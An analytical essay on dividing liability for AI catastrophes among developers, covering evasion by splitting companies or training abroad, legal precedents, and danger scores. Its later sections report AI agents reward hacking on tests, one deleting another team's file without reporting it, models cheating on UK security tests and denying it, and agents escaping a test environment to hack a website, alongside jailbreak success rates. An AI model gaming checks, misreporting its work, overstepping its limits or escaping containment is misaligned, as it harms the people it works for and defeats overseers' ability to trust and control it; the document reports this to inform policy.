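Under some liability formulas, a developer can pay less without reducing its total compute, revenue or usage, by moving some of it to another company or country.

Suppose a developer has 120 units of compute and two rivals have 140 units each. If liability is divided purely in proportion to compute, the developer pays 120/400, or 30 percent, of any bill. If it splits into two companies with 60 units each, each company pays 15 percent, so the owners gain nothing.

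Splitting a company saves its owners money if the law exempts small firms. With a floor of 100 units, the two companies of 60 owe nothing, and each rival's share rises from 35 to 50 percent. On a $100 billion bill, the split saves the owners $30 billion. A legislature could soften the floor by exempting every company's first 100 units. The developer would then have a base of 20 against its rivals' 40 each, and would pay 20 percent. But each new company would get its own exemption, so splitting in two would still cut the owners' share to zero.

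Splitting a company also reduces its liability if shares rise faster than size. A legislature might square each firm's compute, on the theory that the largest developers are disproportionately dangerous. One firm with 120 units of compute would then have a weight of 120² = 14,400, while two firms with 60 units each would have a combined weight of 2 × 60² = 7,200. The split would cut the developer's share of liability from 27 to 16 percent. If the law used the square root instead, firms would gain by merging, and only a formula that gives every unit of compute the same weight would favor neither splitting nor merging.

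Basing liability on each firm's largest training run also rewards mergers. Two firms whose largest runs are 60 units each have a combined base of 120. If they merge, that base falls to 60, and with the same two rivals, their combined share of liability falls from 30 percent to about 18 percent.

Even a proportional formula fails if one of the new companies can't pay. Suppose the developer puts all 120 units in a subsidiary with $1 billion of assets and keeps $50 billion in the parent company. The subsidiary owes $30 billion of a $100 billion bill, pays $1 billion and goes bankrupt. The victims or the rivals bear the other $29 billion, because the parent, like any shareholder, normally loses only what it invested in the subsidiary.

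The subsidiary also has less reason to be careful. *The Judgment Proof Opportunity* (van 't Veld, Rausser and Simon, 1997) models how such firms decide how much to spend on safety. A firm that can pay for any accident keeps spending until another dollar prevents only a dollar of expected damage, while a firm that would go bankrupt counts only what its shareholders would lose. The subsidiary's shareholders would lose $1 billion instead of $30 billion, so it would spend a dollar on safety only if that prevented at least $30 of expected liability.

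### Evidence that firms respond

Oil shipping provides some examples. The US Oil Pollution Act of 1990 effectively removed the dollar limits on liability for spills. Van ’t Veld and colleagues recount that some shippers prepared to divide their fleets into companies that each owned a single ship, and that a Texas trader offered to own refiners' oil until it reached their plants, for at least 10 cents a barrel. Single-ship companies owned 29.6 percent of the ocean-going tankers trading in the United States in 1980 and 45.5 percent in 1991. These figures don't show how much of the increase the new law caused.

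Brooks (2002), in *Liability and Organizational Choice*, found evidence of the opposite reaction in the oil industry, where companies contracted out less after the Exxon Valdez tanker spill increased their liability. Brooks argues that hiring a contractor with little money can backfire, because the contractor takes too little care and the extra accidents create new liability.

The best-known study across industries is *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards* (Ringleb and Wiggins, 1990). Cancer can appear decades after a worker is exposed to a chemical, which gives an employer time to hand the dangerous work to a separate company. Liability for such diseases rose sharply in the early 1970s. Ringleb and Wiggins used regressions to study which American industries small firms entered between 1967 and 1980, measuring an industry's danger by how often its workers encountered proven or suspected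 carcinogens. They found that this danger was strongly associated with the entry of small firms after liability rose.

It is less clear that large firms were splitting. Hansmann and Kraakman, in *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts*, point out that the study doesn't report how many of the small firms were subsidiaries rather than independent companies. In the model by van ’t Veld and colleagues, hazardous industries can fill with small firms even if no large firm divides itself. When size brings no savings in production or safety, a small firm that would go bankrupt after a large accident has lower costs than a rival that would have to pay for the damage, so it can charge less. Van ’t Veld and colleagues see this as adding to Ringleb and Wiggins's explanation, partly because a 1992 study of the same data found more direct evidence that firms in hazardous industries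 had begun doing fewer stages of production themselves.

Existing companies may even grow when their liability rises. Gormley and Matsa (2011), in *Growing Out of Trouble*, followed 2,209 firms whose workers had been exposed to any of 121 chemicals that scientists identified as carcinogens between 1980 and 2006. Within a few years these firms were about 10 percent larger than similar firms, and at least half of the growth came from acquisitions. The growth was concentrated among firms already close to bankruptcy. Managers seem to have bought businesses with steady cash flows partly to protect their own jobs, since the acquisitions tended to lower the buyer's stock price.

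Gormley and Matsa's finding conflicts less with Ringleb and Wiggins's than it seems to. The firms that Gormley and Matsa studied had already exposed their workers, so they couldn't easily escape liability by creating a subsidiary. An AI developer that knows about a liability law in advance can choose its corporate structure before any harm occurs.

The strongest evidence on subsidiaries comes from Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*. Federal appeals courts had disagreed about when Superfund, the American law on cleaning up toxic sites, made a parent company pay for an insolvent subsidiary's pollution. Courts in some regions held the parent liable if it controlled the subsidiary, or could have, while courts in others required victims of pollution to show that the parent had abused the corporate form. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court rejected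 the broader tests, which gave parents more protection in the regions that had used those tests and changed little elsewhere.

Akey and Appel compared plants in the two sets of regions from 1994 to 2003, using a sample of 6,953 parent companies with an average of 2.8 plants each. To isolate the effect of the ruling, they compared plants that had the same parent and plants that used the same chemicals. In the five years after the ruling, plants whose parents had gained protection released 5 to 9 percent more toxic waste into the ground than other plants. The plants with protected parents also took 15 to 17 percent fewer steps to reduce pollution by changing their production processes. The effects were concentrated in subsidiaries with weaker finances, where a parent's protection matters most.

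The plants report their own emissions, though government audits found the figures mostly accurate. The study also measures how firms behave when they already have subsidiaries, not whether they create new ones. Its most useful finding for AI is that the plants took less care while their output and employment didn't detectably change. Tokens, revenue and the other candidate bases mainly measure activity, so they could miss a similar drop in care at an AI developer.

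### Treating a corporate group as one firm

The obvious remedy is to add up the compute, revenue or usage of a whole corporate group, meaning a parent company and all the companies it controls, and to make the parent pay if a subsidiary can't. If the law counts the whole group's compute but holds only the subsidiary with $1 billion liable, the victims still lose $29 billion.

The legal tools that Ball and Ramakrishnan rely on include piercing the corporate veil, which makes owners pay when they have abused the company form, and pooling the assets and debts of related companies in bankruptcy. But under the Bestfoods ruling, an ordinary parent company can appoint a subsidiary's directors, approve its budget and set its general policies without becoming liable. A liability statute therefore needs to state explicitly that parent companies are liable, since judges may not hold them liable otherwise.

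California's SB 53 has a group rule of this kind, counting affiliates' revenue toward its $500 million threshold. Affiliates are companies that control the developer, are controlled by it, or share a controlling owner with it. But the law doesn't make affiliates pay each other's debts.

Like the formula that squares each firm's compute, American tax law long rewarded companies for splitting up. Corporate tax rates rose with income, so a business that operated through ten companies could use the lowest rate ten times. Congress responded by making a "controlled group" share one set of tax brackets. A parent and its subsidiary form such a group if the parent holds at least 80 percent of the subsidiary's votes or value. With a fixed percentage, firms know in advance whether the rule covers them, but they can also avoid it by keeping the parent's stake at 79 percent.

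A ban on evasion can cover arrangements that a percentage test does not. The European Union's Digital Markets Act, a 2022 law on the largest online platforms, forbids companies to split up their services to escape its size thresholds. If a company does so, the European Commission can still apply the law's strictest rules to it.

The words "in order to" are hard to apply because AI companies create new entities for many reasons. In October 2025, for example, funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl took 80 percent of a joint venture that is building a large data center for Meta in Louisiana, while Meta kept 20 percent. The venture brought in outside money for an expensive project, and nothing suggests that Meta wanted to avoid liability. A court dividing liability shouldn't have to guess at motives. It could avoid the question here by counting compute toward whoever uses it, regardless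 of who owns the data center.

Casper and colleagues would treat several legal entities in a formal partnership as a single developer. The rule is aimed at companies that build one model together, including those that publish it half-finished for a partner to continue. Suppose one company trains a model with 60 units of compute and publishes it, and a second company downloads it and adds another 60. Without the rule, the second company could exclude the first 60 units as a free public resource, and neither would reach a floor of 100. The rule gives them a combined base of 120. Because it depends on a contract between the companies, two firms with an informal understanding could escape it. Detailed standards would also have to address projects that many volunteers train together.

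### Counting reactors instead of companies

The Price-Anderson Act takes another approach, for nuclear power. Each large American reactor has its own insurance, and if an accident costs more than that insurance covers, the industry shares the excess. For each reactor, its owner can owe up to about $158 million per accident, in yearly installments. This maximum is the same for every large reactor, whatever its size or safety record.

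An owner can't lower this charge by splitting its company, because the charge applies to each reactor, regardless of how many companies own them. Each owner must also show every year that it could pay an installment. This makes it more likely that a company with few assets could pay something, but it doesn't guarantee the full amount.

Counting physical units creates a different problem when the units get smaller. If the full charge applied to each of twelve 100-megawatt reactors on one site, their owner could owe $1.9 billion, while the owner of a single 1,200-megawatt reactor would owe $158 million. Congress therefore decided in 2005 to count reactors of 100 to 300 megawatts on the same site as one if their combined capacity is no more than 1,300 megawatts.

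Reactors below 100 megawatts don't owe the charge, so a site with six 77-megawatt modules would have 462 megawatts of capacity and pay nothing toward another plant's accident. The floor of 100 units has the same weakness, although engineers had other reasons for making the modules small.

A charge per AI model would need a similar rule for combining small models. It is easy to check whether reactors are on the same site, but models have no natural equivalent of a site, since a developer can put ten small models behind one product or use one model in ten products. Compute is easier to add up, so a proportional compute base needs no such rule as long as it counts all of a group's training runs, including the run for an affiliate's large model from which the developer distilled its own.

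Lawmakers could also borrow the nuclear system's insurance requirement. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) recommends requiring AI developers to insure against catastrophes and capping their liability well above what they could pay themselves. The insurance would cover losses that a thinly funded subsidiary couldn't.

There is some evidence that this changes behavior. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* describes a study of a 2001 Texas law that required oil and gas drillers to buy insurance for damage that exceeded their own assets. The economist Judson Boomhower compared how small and large drillers responded, and found that small drillers' environmental records improved and that they produced less. But AI developers would need far more coverage. The firm in the example would need $30 billion, while nuclear plants must buy about $500 million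 of accident insurance per site. A guarantee from the parent company is more realistic, along with as much insurance as insurers will sell.

### A laboratory, its investor and a joint venture

The rules for corporate groups work well when a parent owns all of a subsidiary, but AI companies often have looser ties. Suppose a cloud company uses 120 units of compute for its own models and owns 30 percent of the voting shares in a laboratory that uses 90 units. Each also owns half of a joint venture that uses 50 units. Two unrelated rivals use 120 units each, and the law exempts any firm or group that uses fewer than 100 units.

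| How the law treats the three companies | Laboratory | Joint venture | Cloud company | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separately | 0% | 0% | 33% | 33% |
| As a group if one owns more than half of another | 0% | 0% | 33% | 33% |
| As a group if one owns a quarter or more of another | – | – | – | 52% |
| Separately, but with the venture's compute divided between its owners | 23% | – | 29% | 52% |

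A majority-ownership test has no effect, because neither owner holds more than half of the venture and the cloud company holds only 30 percent of the laboratory. On a $100 billion bill, the three companies together would pay about $19 billion less than if all their compute counted.

American banking law sets a lower limit. A company controls a bank if it holds at least 25 percent of a class of the bank's voting shares. That limit would put all three companies in one group, but the cloud company could reduce its stake to 24 percent and keep its influence through its chip contracts. A low limit can also be too broad. If the cloud company owned 30 percent of each of two competing laboratories, both would be in the same group, and a rule that made group members pay each other's bills would force one laboratory to pay its competitor's.

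Dividing the joint venture's compute between its owners avoids most of these problems, because nobody has to decide who controls whom. Each owner counts half of the venture's 50 units, so the laboratory has 115 and the cloud company has 145. The owners should also guarantee the venture's debts in the same proportions, in case the victims can sue only the venture. This method fails if the companies cooperate without jointly owning anything. A court would then have to look at their contracts, as Casper and colleagues suggest.

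Without the floor, the three companies would pay 52 percent under any of these rules. A legislature that wants to exempt startups could set the floor so low that splitting a large developer into exempt companies would be impractical. With a floor of 1 unit instead of 100, the first developer in this section would have to divide its 120 units among more than 120 companies.

### Moving training to another country

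A trained model is a file, so a developer can train it in one country and use it in another. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte. Sending it anywhere in the world over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection takes less than 15 minutes.

Companies already train abroad for reasons unrelated to liability. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that the Chinese companies Alibaba and ByteDance were training their newest language models in Southeast Asian data centers to get access to Nvidia chips. Earlier that year, The Wall Street Journal described four Chinese engineers who had flown to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives of training data, which they used on rented servers there. American companies are also building abroad. In May 2025, OpenAI and several partners announced a one-gigawatt computing project in Abu Dhabi.

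If a law counted only domestic compute, a developer could lower its share of liability by moving compute abroad. Suppose the developer with 120 units moves 90 of them abroad while its rivals keep all 280 of theirs at home. Its share falls from 30 percent to 30/310, or 9.7 percent. If a $100 billion catastrophe has a 1 percent chance of happening each year, the move reduces the developer's expected liability by about $203 million a year. That is only about half a percent of what Anthropic was spending on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, so liability alone probably wouldn't persuade a leading developer to build its data centers elsewhere. But a developer that already has data centers in several countries could save the money just by choosing which work to do in each country.

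Lawmakers must decide separately which developers to cover and whether to count those developers' domestic or worldwide activity. Coverage could depend on where the computers are, where developers sell the model, or where the harm happens. A country could, for example, cover every developer that sells a model there and then divide liability among them by their worldwide compute.

| Coverage depends on | Compute the law can count | Revenue, tokens and users | Who escapes |
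|---|---|---|---|
| Where the computers are | Local compute, with good evidence | Tokens from local servers, but not necessarily sales | Firms that train elsewhere |
| Where the model is sold | Worldwide compute, if sellers must report it | Local or worldwide figures | Firms that sell nothing there |
| Where the harm happens | Worldwide compute, if courts can get the records | Worldwide figures, with the same condition | Firms beyond the courts' reach |

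One advantage of basing coverage on the computers' location is that a government can inspect a data center in its own territory and demand the operator's records, even if the developer sells nothing and keeps its models in-house. But a country's liability rules could then cover foreign companies that rent chips there while missing a domestic company that trains abroad and sells at home.

A law can instead depend on sales, as the European Union's AI Act does. It applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Training compute counts toward the Act's threshold for systemic risk wherever the chips are located. Developers must record the compute and time they used for training and give the records to the European Commission's AI Office on request. With some exceptions for open models, developers based outside the EU must also appoint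 a representative there. The Commission can impose fines of up to 3 percent of a company's worldwide revenue, or €15 million if that is more. The Act doesn't divide liability for a catastrophe, but similar record-keeping rules could establish each firm's compute before one happens.

The AI Act is weak for this purpose because a developer can stay out of the EU market. Its preamble suggests that a model isn't on the market if a company uses it purely for internal processes and it doesn't affect the rights of people in the EU, so a dangerous model in a foreign laboratory could fall outside the law until it escaped. Models can also reach a market without their developer's permission. In 2024, Meta's license for the versions of Llama 3.2 that process images excluded people and companies based in the EU, but the license couldn't stop someone there from obtaining a copy.

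Coverage based on harm has neither gap. If malicious code shuts down a power grid, the victims' home country has a clear interest in the case, even if the model's developer never sold anything there. For most torts, EU courts already apply by default the law of the country where the damage occurred.

American courts require a stronger connection to the defendant. In *J. McIntyre Machinery v. Nicastro* (2011), a British company's metal-cutting machine severed four of a New Jersey worker's fingers. The US Supreme Court ruled that New Jersey's courts had no power over the company because it sold its machines through an American distributor and hadn't aimed its business at that state. If an attacker used a foreign developer's model in New Jersey, the developer might make the same argument. Under a 2025 Supreme Court decision, Congress has more freedom to bring foreign defendants into federal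 court than states have to bring them into state court.

Even a valid judgment may be worthless if the developer has no assets in the country where it was issued and the developer's home courts won't enforce it. If developers beyond the courts' reach account for 30 percent of the worldwide base, victims would recover only 70 percent of their damages under New York's DES rule.

A sensible law would cover both developers that sell in the country and those whose models do harm there, and would count their worldwide activity. The law could require developers to report that activity, accept the jurisdiction of the country's courts and provide a guarantee from their parent company before selling there. Courts would then have far fewer developers to pursue after a catastrophe.

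US tax law offers a precedent for counting a company's activity outside the state that charges it. California used to tax some multinational groups on a fraction of their worldwide income. The British bank Barclays challenged the method, partly because collecting figures from all its foreign companies was expensive. The US Supreme Court upheld the method in 1994, noting that the state's rules allowed reasonable approximations when exact figures were too hard to get.

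### What a court could find out about foreign compute

A court has the most power over a developer that is already a party to the case. In 1987, the US Supreme Court held that American judges can order a foreign company that is a party to produce documents from abroad, without first asking its government for help under a treaty. A developer's internal logs would show how many chips it used, for how long and for which models.

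Foreign law may forbid the developer to comply with an American court's order for records. China's Data Security Law of 2021 bars organizations from giving data stored in China to foreign courts without government approval. If the developer rented chips from a Malaysian company that does no business in the United States, an American judge would have to ask Malaysian authorities for the company's records, which could take a long time and might fail. If the chips belong to an American cloud company's Malaysian subsidiary, the judge can usually order the parent company to produce records that it controls.

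Anyone can count the parameters in an open-weight model, but estimating its training compute with the formula C ≈ 6ND also requires the number of training tokens, which the weights don't show. A developer that trained on 30 trillion tokens but reports only 10 trillion hides two-thirds of its pretraining compute. Training that takes place in several countries is even harder to reconstruct, because each cloud company sees only the work on its own chips.

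If a developer refuses to produce records, the law could assign it a high figure, which for compute could be the top of the range from an outside estimate. A developer whose true figure was lower would then have a reason to open its records, unless its government prevented it. American judges can already treat disputed facts as proven against a party that disobeys an order to produce evidence.

Revenue is easier to trace across borders. A parent company's consolidated accounts combine the sales of all its subsidiaries and leave out sales between them, so moving a data center or an invoice to a foreign subsidiary doesn't change the total. Z.AI and MiniMax, two of the Chinese developers that American agencies accused of distillation, listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 and publish audited revenue. An American court could use those figures without access to either company's servers. But private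 companies abroad may publish nothing, and a developer can still move sales to a partner it doesn't control.

Token counts have most of the same problems as compute, because the developer keeps the logs on its servers and can send requests to servers in any country.

User counts depend much less on where the computers are. Outside firms can estimate how many people use an app by studying devices and web traffic in the users' countries, as they did for the European Commission's supervisory fee.

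## How each base compares with measured danger

Ideally, a legislature would compare each base with the danger of each developer's work and choose the closest match. Public data allow only a small part of that comparison. The table covers the five developers whose compute Epoch AI estimates: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, and SpaceXAI, which was called xAI until SpaceX bought it.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Meta | SpaceXAI |
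|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest training run with published figures | | | | 5 × 10^25 FLOP (April 2025) | |
| Company compute at the end of 2025, in H100 equivalents | 1.74 million | 1.19 million | 1.58 million | 996,000 | 635,000 |
| 90 percent range, in millions | 1.25–2.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 1.01–2.55 | 0.61–1.64 | 0.59–0.79 |
| Share of the five firms' compute | 28% | 19% | 26% | 16% | 10% |
| AI revenue, 2025 | $13.1 billion | $4.6 billion | | | |
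| AI revenue, 2026 | $35 billion (forecast for the year) | $33.2 billion (January–September) | | | |
| Tokens per minute through the API | 6 billion (October 2025) | | 10 billion (February 2026) | | |
| Users | 800 million a week (October 2025) | | 750 million a month (February 2026) | 1 billion a month (May 2025) | |

Meta's training compute figure is for Llama 4 Behemoth, which it never released. Meta said the model had 288 billion active parameters and was trained on more than 30 trillion tokens, which is enough to estimate its training compute with the 6ND formula. Anthropic gave no figure for its largest training run in its disclosure about its 2026 models. Some figures are missing from the revenue rows, partly because SpaceX reports its AI laboratory's revenue together with that of the social network X.

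Only the compute row gives shares for all five firms. On a $100 billion bill, OpenAI would owe $28 billion and SpaceXAI $10 billion. Epoch AI's two estimates for OpenAI are close, at 1.74 million H100 equivalents based on power and 1.64 million based on spending. The Google DeepMind estimate depends on a guess about how much of Google's computing the laboratory uses, which could be anywhere from a third to two-thirds. If the other four estimates are exactly right, Google DeepMind's bill could be between $18 billion and $36 billion.

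These figures are also a year old. By mid-2026 SpaceXAI had about 1.1 million H100 equivalents for its own use, even after SpaceX had rented a whole data center to Anthropic. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 spending.

OpenAI and Anthropic are the only two firms with figures for both compute and revenue. If they alone split $100 billion, Anthropic's bill would depend heavily on the base:

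| Base | Anthropic's bill |
|---|---|
| Company compute at the end of 2025 | $41 billion |
| Revenue in 2025 | $26 billion |
| Revenue in 2026 | $49 billion |

The first two rows describe the same company at about the same time, yet they differ by $15 billion.

For OpenAI and Google, the choice between compute and API tokens matters less. In October 2025, Google's API handled 7 billion tokens a minute and OpenAI's handled 6 billion. OpenAI would pay 46 percent of a bill split between the two firms by API tokens, and 52 percent of one split by compute. But API tokens exclude ChatGPT and most of Google's own products, where the two firms' shares of usage could be very different.

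### What is known about danger

Some evidence on danger comes from capability indexes, which combine many benchmarks into one score. Claude Fable 5.2 scores 179.4 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scores 176.4 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Anthropic ran its own models at their best internal settings and OpenAI's at their public settings, so the gap may not be real. OpenAI also has its own version of the index, according to the table of contents of Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026).

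A three-point gap would be small in any case, since Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives a range of 151.5 to 158.4 for a single model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro. On this evidence, OpenAI and Anthropic have about equally capable models, although OpenAI had nearly 50 percent more compute at the end of 2025.

A legislature couldn't divide liability in proportion to these scores because their zero point is arbitrary. OpenAI's GPT-4o, from 2024, scores 127. If OpenAI and the developer of Fable 5.2 split liability in proportion to their models' scores, OpenAI would owe 41 percent, even though GPT-4o can do far less damage. Someone would first have to convert the scores into a scale on which twice the number means twice the danger.

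A regulator can also learn little from a general score about particular threats, such as help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separately assesses biological and chemical, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement capabilities against OpenAI's own levels, "High" and "Critical". Google and Anthropic use different levels and tests. A regulator can learn from these documents whether a developer thinks its model has reached one of the developer's own levels, but not how much more dangerous one firm's model is than another's.

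Outside testers can give every firm's models the same test. In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public tracker with 17 benchmarks. Two of them measure how often safeguards fail when someone uses a jailbreak, a prompt written to get around a model's refusals, to seek help with chemical or biological weapons. A single attempt to get help with biological weapons succeeds 2.9 percent of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2 percent against Google's Gemini 4 Neon. For chemical weapons the figures are 1.4 and 5.7 percent.

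It would be natural to conclude that Gemini is about twice as dangerous as Astra in biology. But an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt is independent and p is the chance that one succeeds, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n

After 50 attempts, the chance that the model has given in is 77 percent for Astra and 96 percent for Gemini, so Gemini is only a quarter more likely to give in. If the developer closes the attacker's account after five attempts, the chances are 14 and 27 percent, and the gap is almost twofold again. The right ratio therefore depends on the developer's monitoring, which a test of the model alone doesn't measure. These rates also don't show how useful the answers would be to someone building a weapon.

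### Cheating in Gray Swan's tests

Another of Gray Swan's benchmarks measures reward hacking, in which an AI agent takes a shortcut that appears to complete a task without doing it properly. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 simulated workplaces, and the agent tries each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file another team was still using, then finished without reporting it.

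GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, the lowest rate of the 20 models tested. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1 percent, while SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9 percent and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent (InternetUA, *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти*, 2026).

These results don't correspond to compute. The table below compares one recent model from each of four developers. The last column divides liability in proportion to compute multiplied by the cheating rate, as if that rate were a complete measure of danger per unit of compute.

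| | Cheating rate | Share by compute | Share by compute × cheating rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT-6.2 Astra) | 0.8% | 34% | 3% |
| Anthropic (Claude Fable 5.2) | 4.1% | 23% | 10% |
| Google DeepMind (Gemini 4 Neon) | 8.0% | 31% | 25% |
| SpaceXAI (Grok 4.7) | 50.9% | 12% | 63% |

SpaceXAI has the least compute of the four firms but would pay the most. Its 63 percent share of liability shouldn't be read as an estimate of its share of the danger. The table does show how much a score can change the result when it varies more than size does. The highest cheating rate is more than 60 times the lowest, while the largest firm has less than three times the compute of the smallest.

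Each firm's share also depends on which model represents it. Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 percent of runs, Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 percent and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent. If Flash represented Google in the table, Google's share would rise from 25 to 72 percent. A score for a whole company would therefore need to average its models, weighted by a measure such as usage.

### What five firms can show

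Even with a perfect measure of danger, data from five firms couldn't establish that a base works in general. With five points on a graph, R² (the fraction of the variation that a straight line explains) has to reach about 0.77 before statisticians would normally rule out luck. This test matters because a law has to work for years, and the five firms' positions change quickly. It wouldn't matter for dividing a bill today if only these five firms were liable, because they would be the whole population and not a sample.

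Even a few cases can count against the claim that a firm with more compute must be more likely to have misbehaving agents, and in this test OpenAI and SpaceXAI do. The results also support the earlier argument that danger per unit differs between firms. They can't show that compute is useless as a base, because the damage a misbehaving model can do depends on its capabilities and on how many copies are running, and both require compute.

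The test used to measure danger may mislead. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported that five models from OpenAI and Anthropic had all tried to cheat on its cybersecurity tests. Most did not admit it when asked, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026). *最新安全评估报告* (智东西, 2026), a Chinese news report, gives the rates as 11.4 to 14.1 percent of attempts for OpenAI's three models and 7.8 and 9.1 percent for Anthropic's two. In Gray Swan's test five months later, OpenAI had the lower rates. That test used newer models and different tasks, so the two results don't contradict each other, but a liability score based on the UK tests would have favored Anthropic, and one based on Gray Swan's would have favored OpenAI.

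The connection between such tests and catastrophes is also uncertain. One argument for it, made in the headline of Cawley (2026), *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, is that a model that cheats when little is at stake may also cheat when much more is. There is some evidence for this. InternetUA mentions Anthropic research in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously. It also reports that in July a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked the website Hugging Face while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

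No AI system has yet caused a catastrophe of the kind this liability would cover, so none of these tests can be checked against a real one. For example, nobody can tell whether a firm whose agents cheat in 50 percent of runs is more likely to cause a catastrophe than a firm whose agents cheat in 1 percent, or how much more likely.

### How banks pay for deposit insurance

Gray Swan's results suggest that a formula should include both a firm's size and some measure of how dangerous its work is relative to its size. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which repays depositors when an American bank fails, has the best-developed formula of this kind. Each bank pays a base multiplied by a rate, which is higher for riskier banks. Friedman's proposal for AI would follow this formula.

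From the 1930s until 2011, the base for FDIC deposit insurance premiums was essentially a bank's domestic deposits. This favored the biggest banks, because they raise a lot of money in other ways, such as issuing bonds. Small banks held about 20 percent of the industry's assets but paid about 30 percent of the premiums. In 2010 Congress told the FDIC to instead use a bank's average total assets minus its tangible equity, which is roughly everything the bank owes.

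The FDIC changed the base for its premiums from domestic deposits to assets minus equity. Under this change, a small bank with $1 billion of assets, $850 million of deposits and $100 million of equity would see its base rise only slightly, from $850 million to $900 million. A giant bank with $1 trillion of assets, $500 billion of domestic deposits and $80 billion of equity would see its base rise from $500 billion to $920 billion. The FDIC lowered its rates at the same time, and total premiums from banks with less than $10 billion of assets fell by about a third. The old base left out part of the largest banks' activity, much as revenue leaves out AI models that a developer uses only internally.

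In 2011 the FDIC also introduced scorecards for setting the rates of large banks, those with at least $10 billion of assets. The first part is a performance score, which has three components:

- Bank examiners' confidential ratings count for 30 percent.
- The bank's ability to withstand losses on its loans and other assets counts for 50 percent.
- Its ability to withstand a loss of funding counts for 20 percent.

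The second part estimates how much the FDIC would lose if the bank failed, and can raise or lower the performance score by up to 20 percent. Finally, the FDIC can add or subtract up to 15 points for risks that the scorecard misses. The result, S, runs from 30 for the safest banks to 90 for the riskiest. Under the rates that took effect in 2023, and before some smaller adjustments, the yearly rate in hundredths of a percent is

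5 + 27 × [1.4245 × (S/100)³ − 0.0385]

A score of 30 gives a rate of 5, a score of 60 gives 12.3 and a score of 90 gives 32. A bank with a base of $100 billion would pay $50 million, $123 million or $320 million a year. Because the formula cubes the score, cutting it by ten points saves a risky bank more than a safe one. The riskiest bank pays a little over six times as much as the safest bank of the same size.

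The structure suits AI quite well because danger, defined as the probability of a catastrophe times its size, also has two parts. A scorecard could use tests of safeguards to estimate the probability and tests of capability to estimate the size. Unlike a division based on compute alone, it would reward a developer for adding safeguards.

The FDIC, however, can check its scores against bank failures. Nearly 500 American banks failed from 2008 to 2013, and the FDIC used data on past failures to set the rates for small banks. Few large banks had failed, so it relied partly on its own experts' rankings for them. A scorecard for AI would have to rely entirely on experts.

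Scores can be wrong even with good data and examiners inside the banks. Examiners rated Silicon Valley Bank satisfactory overall until mid-2022, and it failed in March 2023.

### A bill that arrived after the measurement

The aftermath of that failure is a closer precedent for an AI catastrophe than ordinary premiums, because the FDIC had to divide a fixed loss among the surviving banks. The government had protected all deposits at Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank, including those above the usual $250,000 insurance limit. In November 2023 the FDIC decided to recover the cost, which it then estimated at $16.3 billion, through a special assessment.

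The FDIC based each bank's charge on its uninsured deposits at the end of 2022, with the first $5 billion exempt, and used no risk scores. It reasoned that banks with large uninsured deposits had benefited most from the rescue. Each banking group got a single $5 billion exemption to share among its banks, so that it couldn't use the exemption several times.

The measurement date had already passed when the banks failed, so no bank could move its deposits to lower its share. But many banks restated their figures in 2023, as it became clear that uninsured deposits might determine what they paid. Bank of America lowered its figure by about $125 billion. At the rate the FDIC first set, about 0.27 percent over two years, a reduction of that size would save a bank roughly $336 million. In July 2023 the FDIC warned that some banks had wrongly left out deposits backed by collateral or belonging to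 their own subsidiaries.

A restatement can be honest. Banks had little reason to count uninsured deposits precisely before money depended on the number, and some may have found real mistakes. AI developers would be in the same position with their compute or token counts. A law should therefore require regular audits of the base before any catastrophe and limit later corrections.

### Volume and toxicity

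Superfund law offers a simpler way to combine size with danger. When several companies have polluted a site, a court can divide the cleanup costs using whatever factors it considers fair. Judges often use a list that Al Gore proposed as a congressman in 1980, although it never became part of the statute. The list includes the amount and toxicity of each company's waste, how much care the company took and how well it cooperated with officials.

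Suppose one company dumped 900 barrels of waste and another dumped 100 barrels that were ten times as toxic. The first would pay 90 percent if liability were divided by volume. If a judge instead multiplied volume by toxicity, the totals would be 900 and 1,000, so the first would pay 47 percent and the second 53 percent.

The government also considers both the amount and the toxicity of a company's waste when it offers early settlements to minor polluters. A company qualifies only if both are minimal compared with the other waste at the site. An equivalent rule for AI would exempt a startup from liability only if it was small and its models weren't unusually dangerous.

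Toxicity is easier to assess than the danger of an AI model. A chemist can test what is in a barrel, and a better safety team doesn't change the contents. Even so, judges have no exact way to compare a chemical that causes cancer with one that poisons fish. A danger score for AI would require a similar judgment about how to weigh help with a biological weapon against help with a cyberattack.

### An AI version

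With a score s_i for each firm, its share of the bill becomes

s_i b_i / Σ(s b)

This formula divides liability by danger, using a tester's score in place of r, the unknown danger per unit. Suppose Firm A uses 70 units of compute and Firm B uses 30. A tester scores A at 1 and B, which has weaker safeguards, at 4.

| | A's share | B's share |
|---|---|---|
| Compute alone | 70% | 30% |
| Compute × score | 37% | 63% |
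| Compute × score after B improves from 4 to 2 | 54% | 46% |

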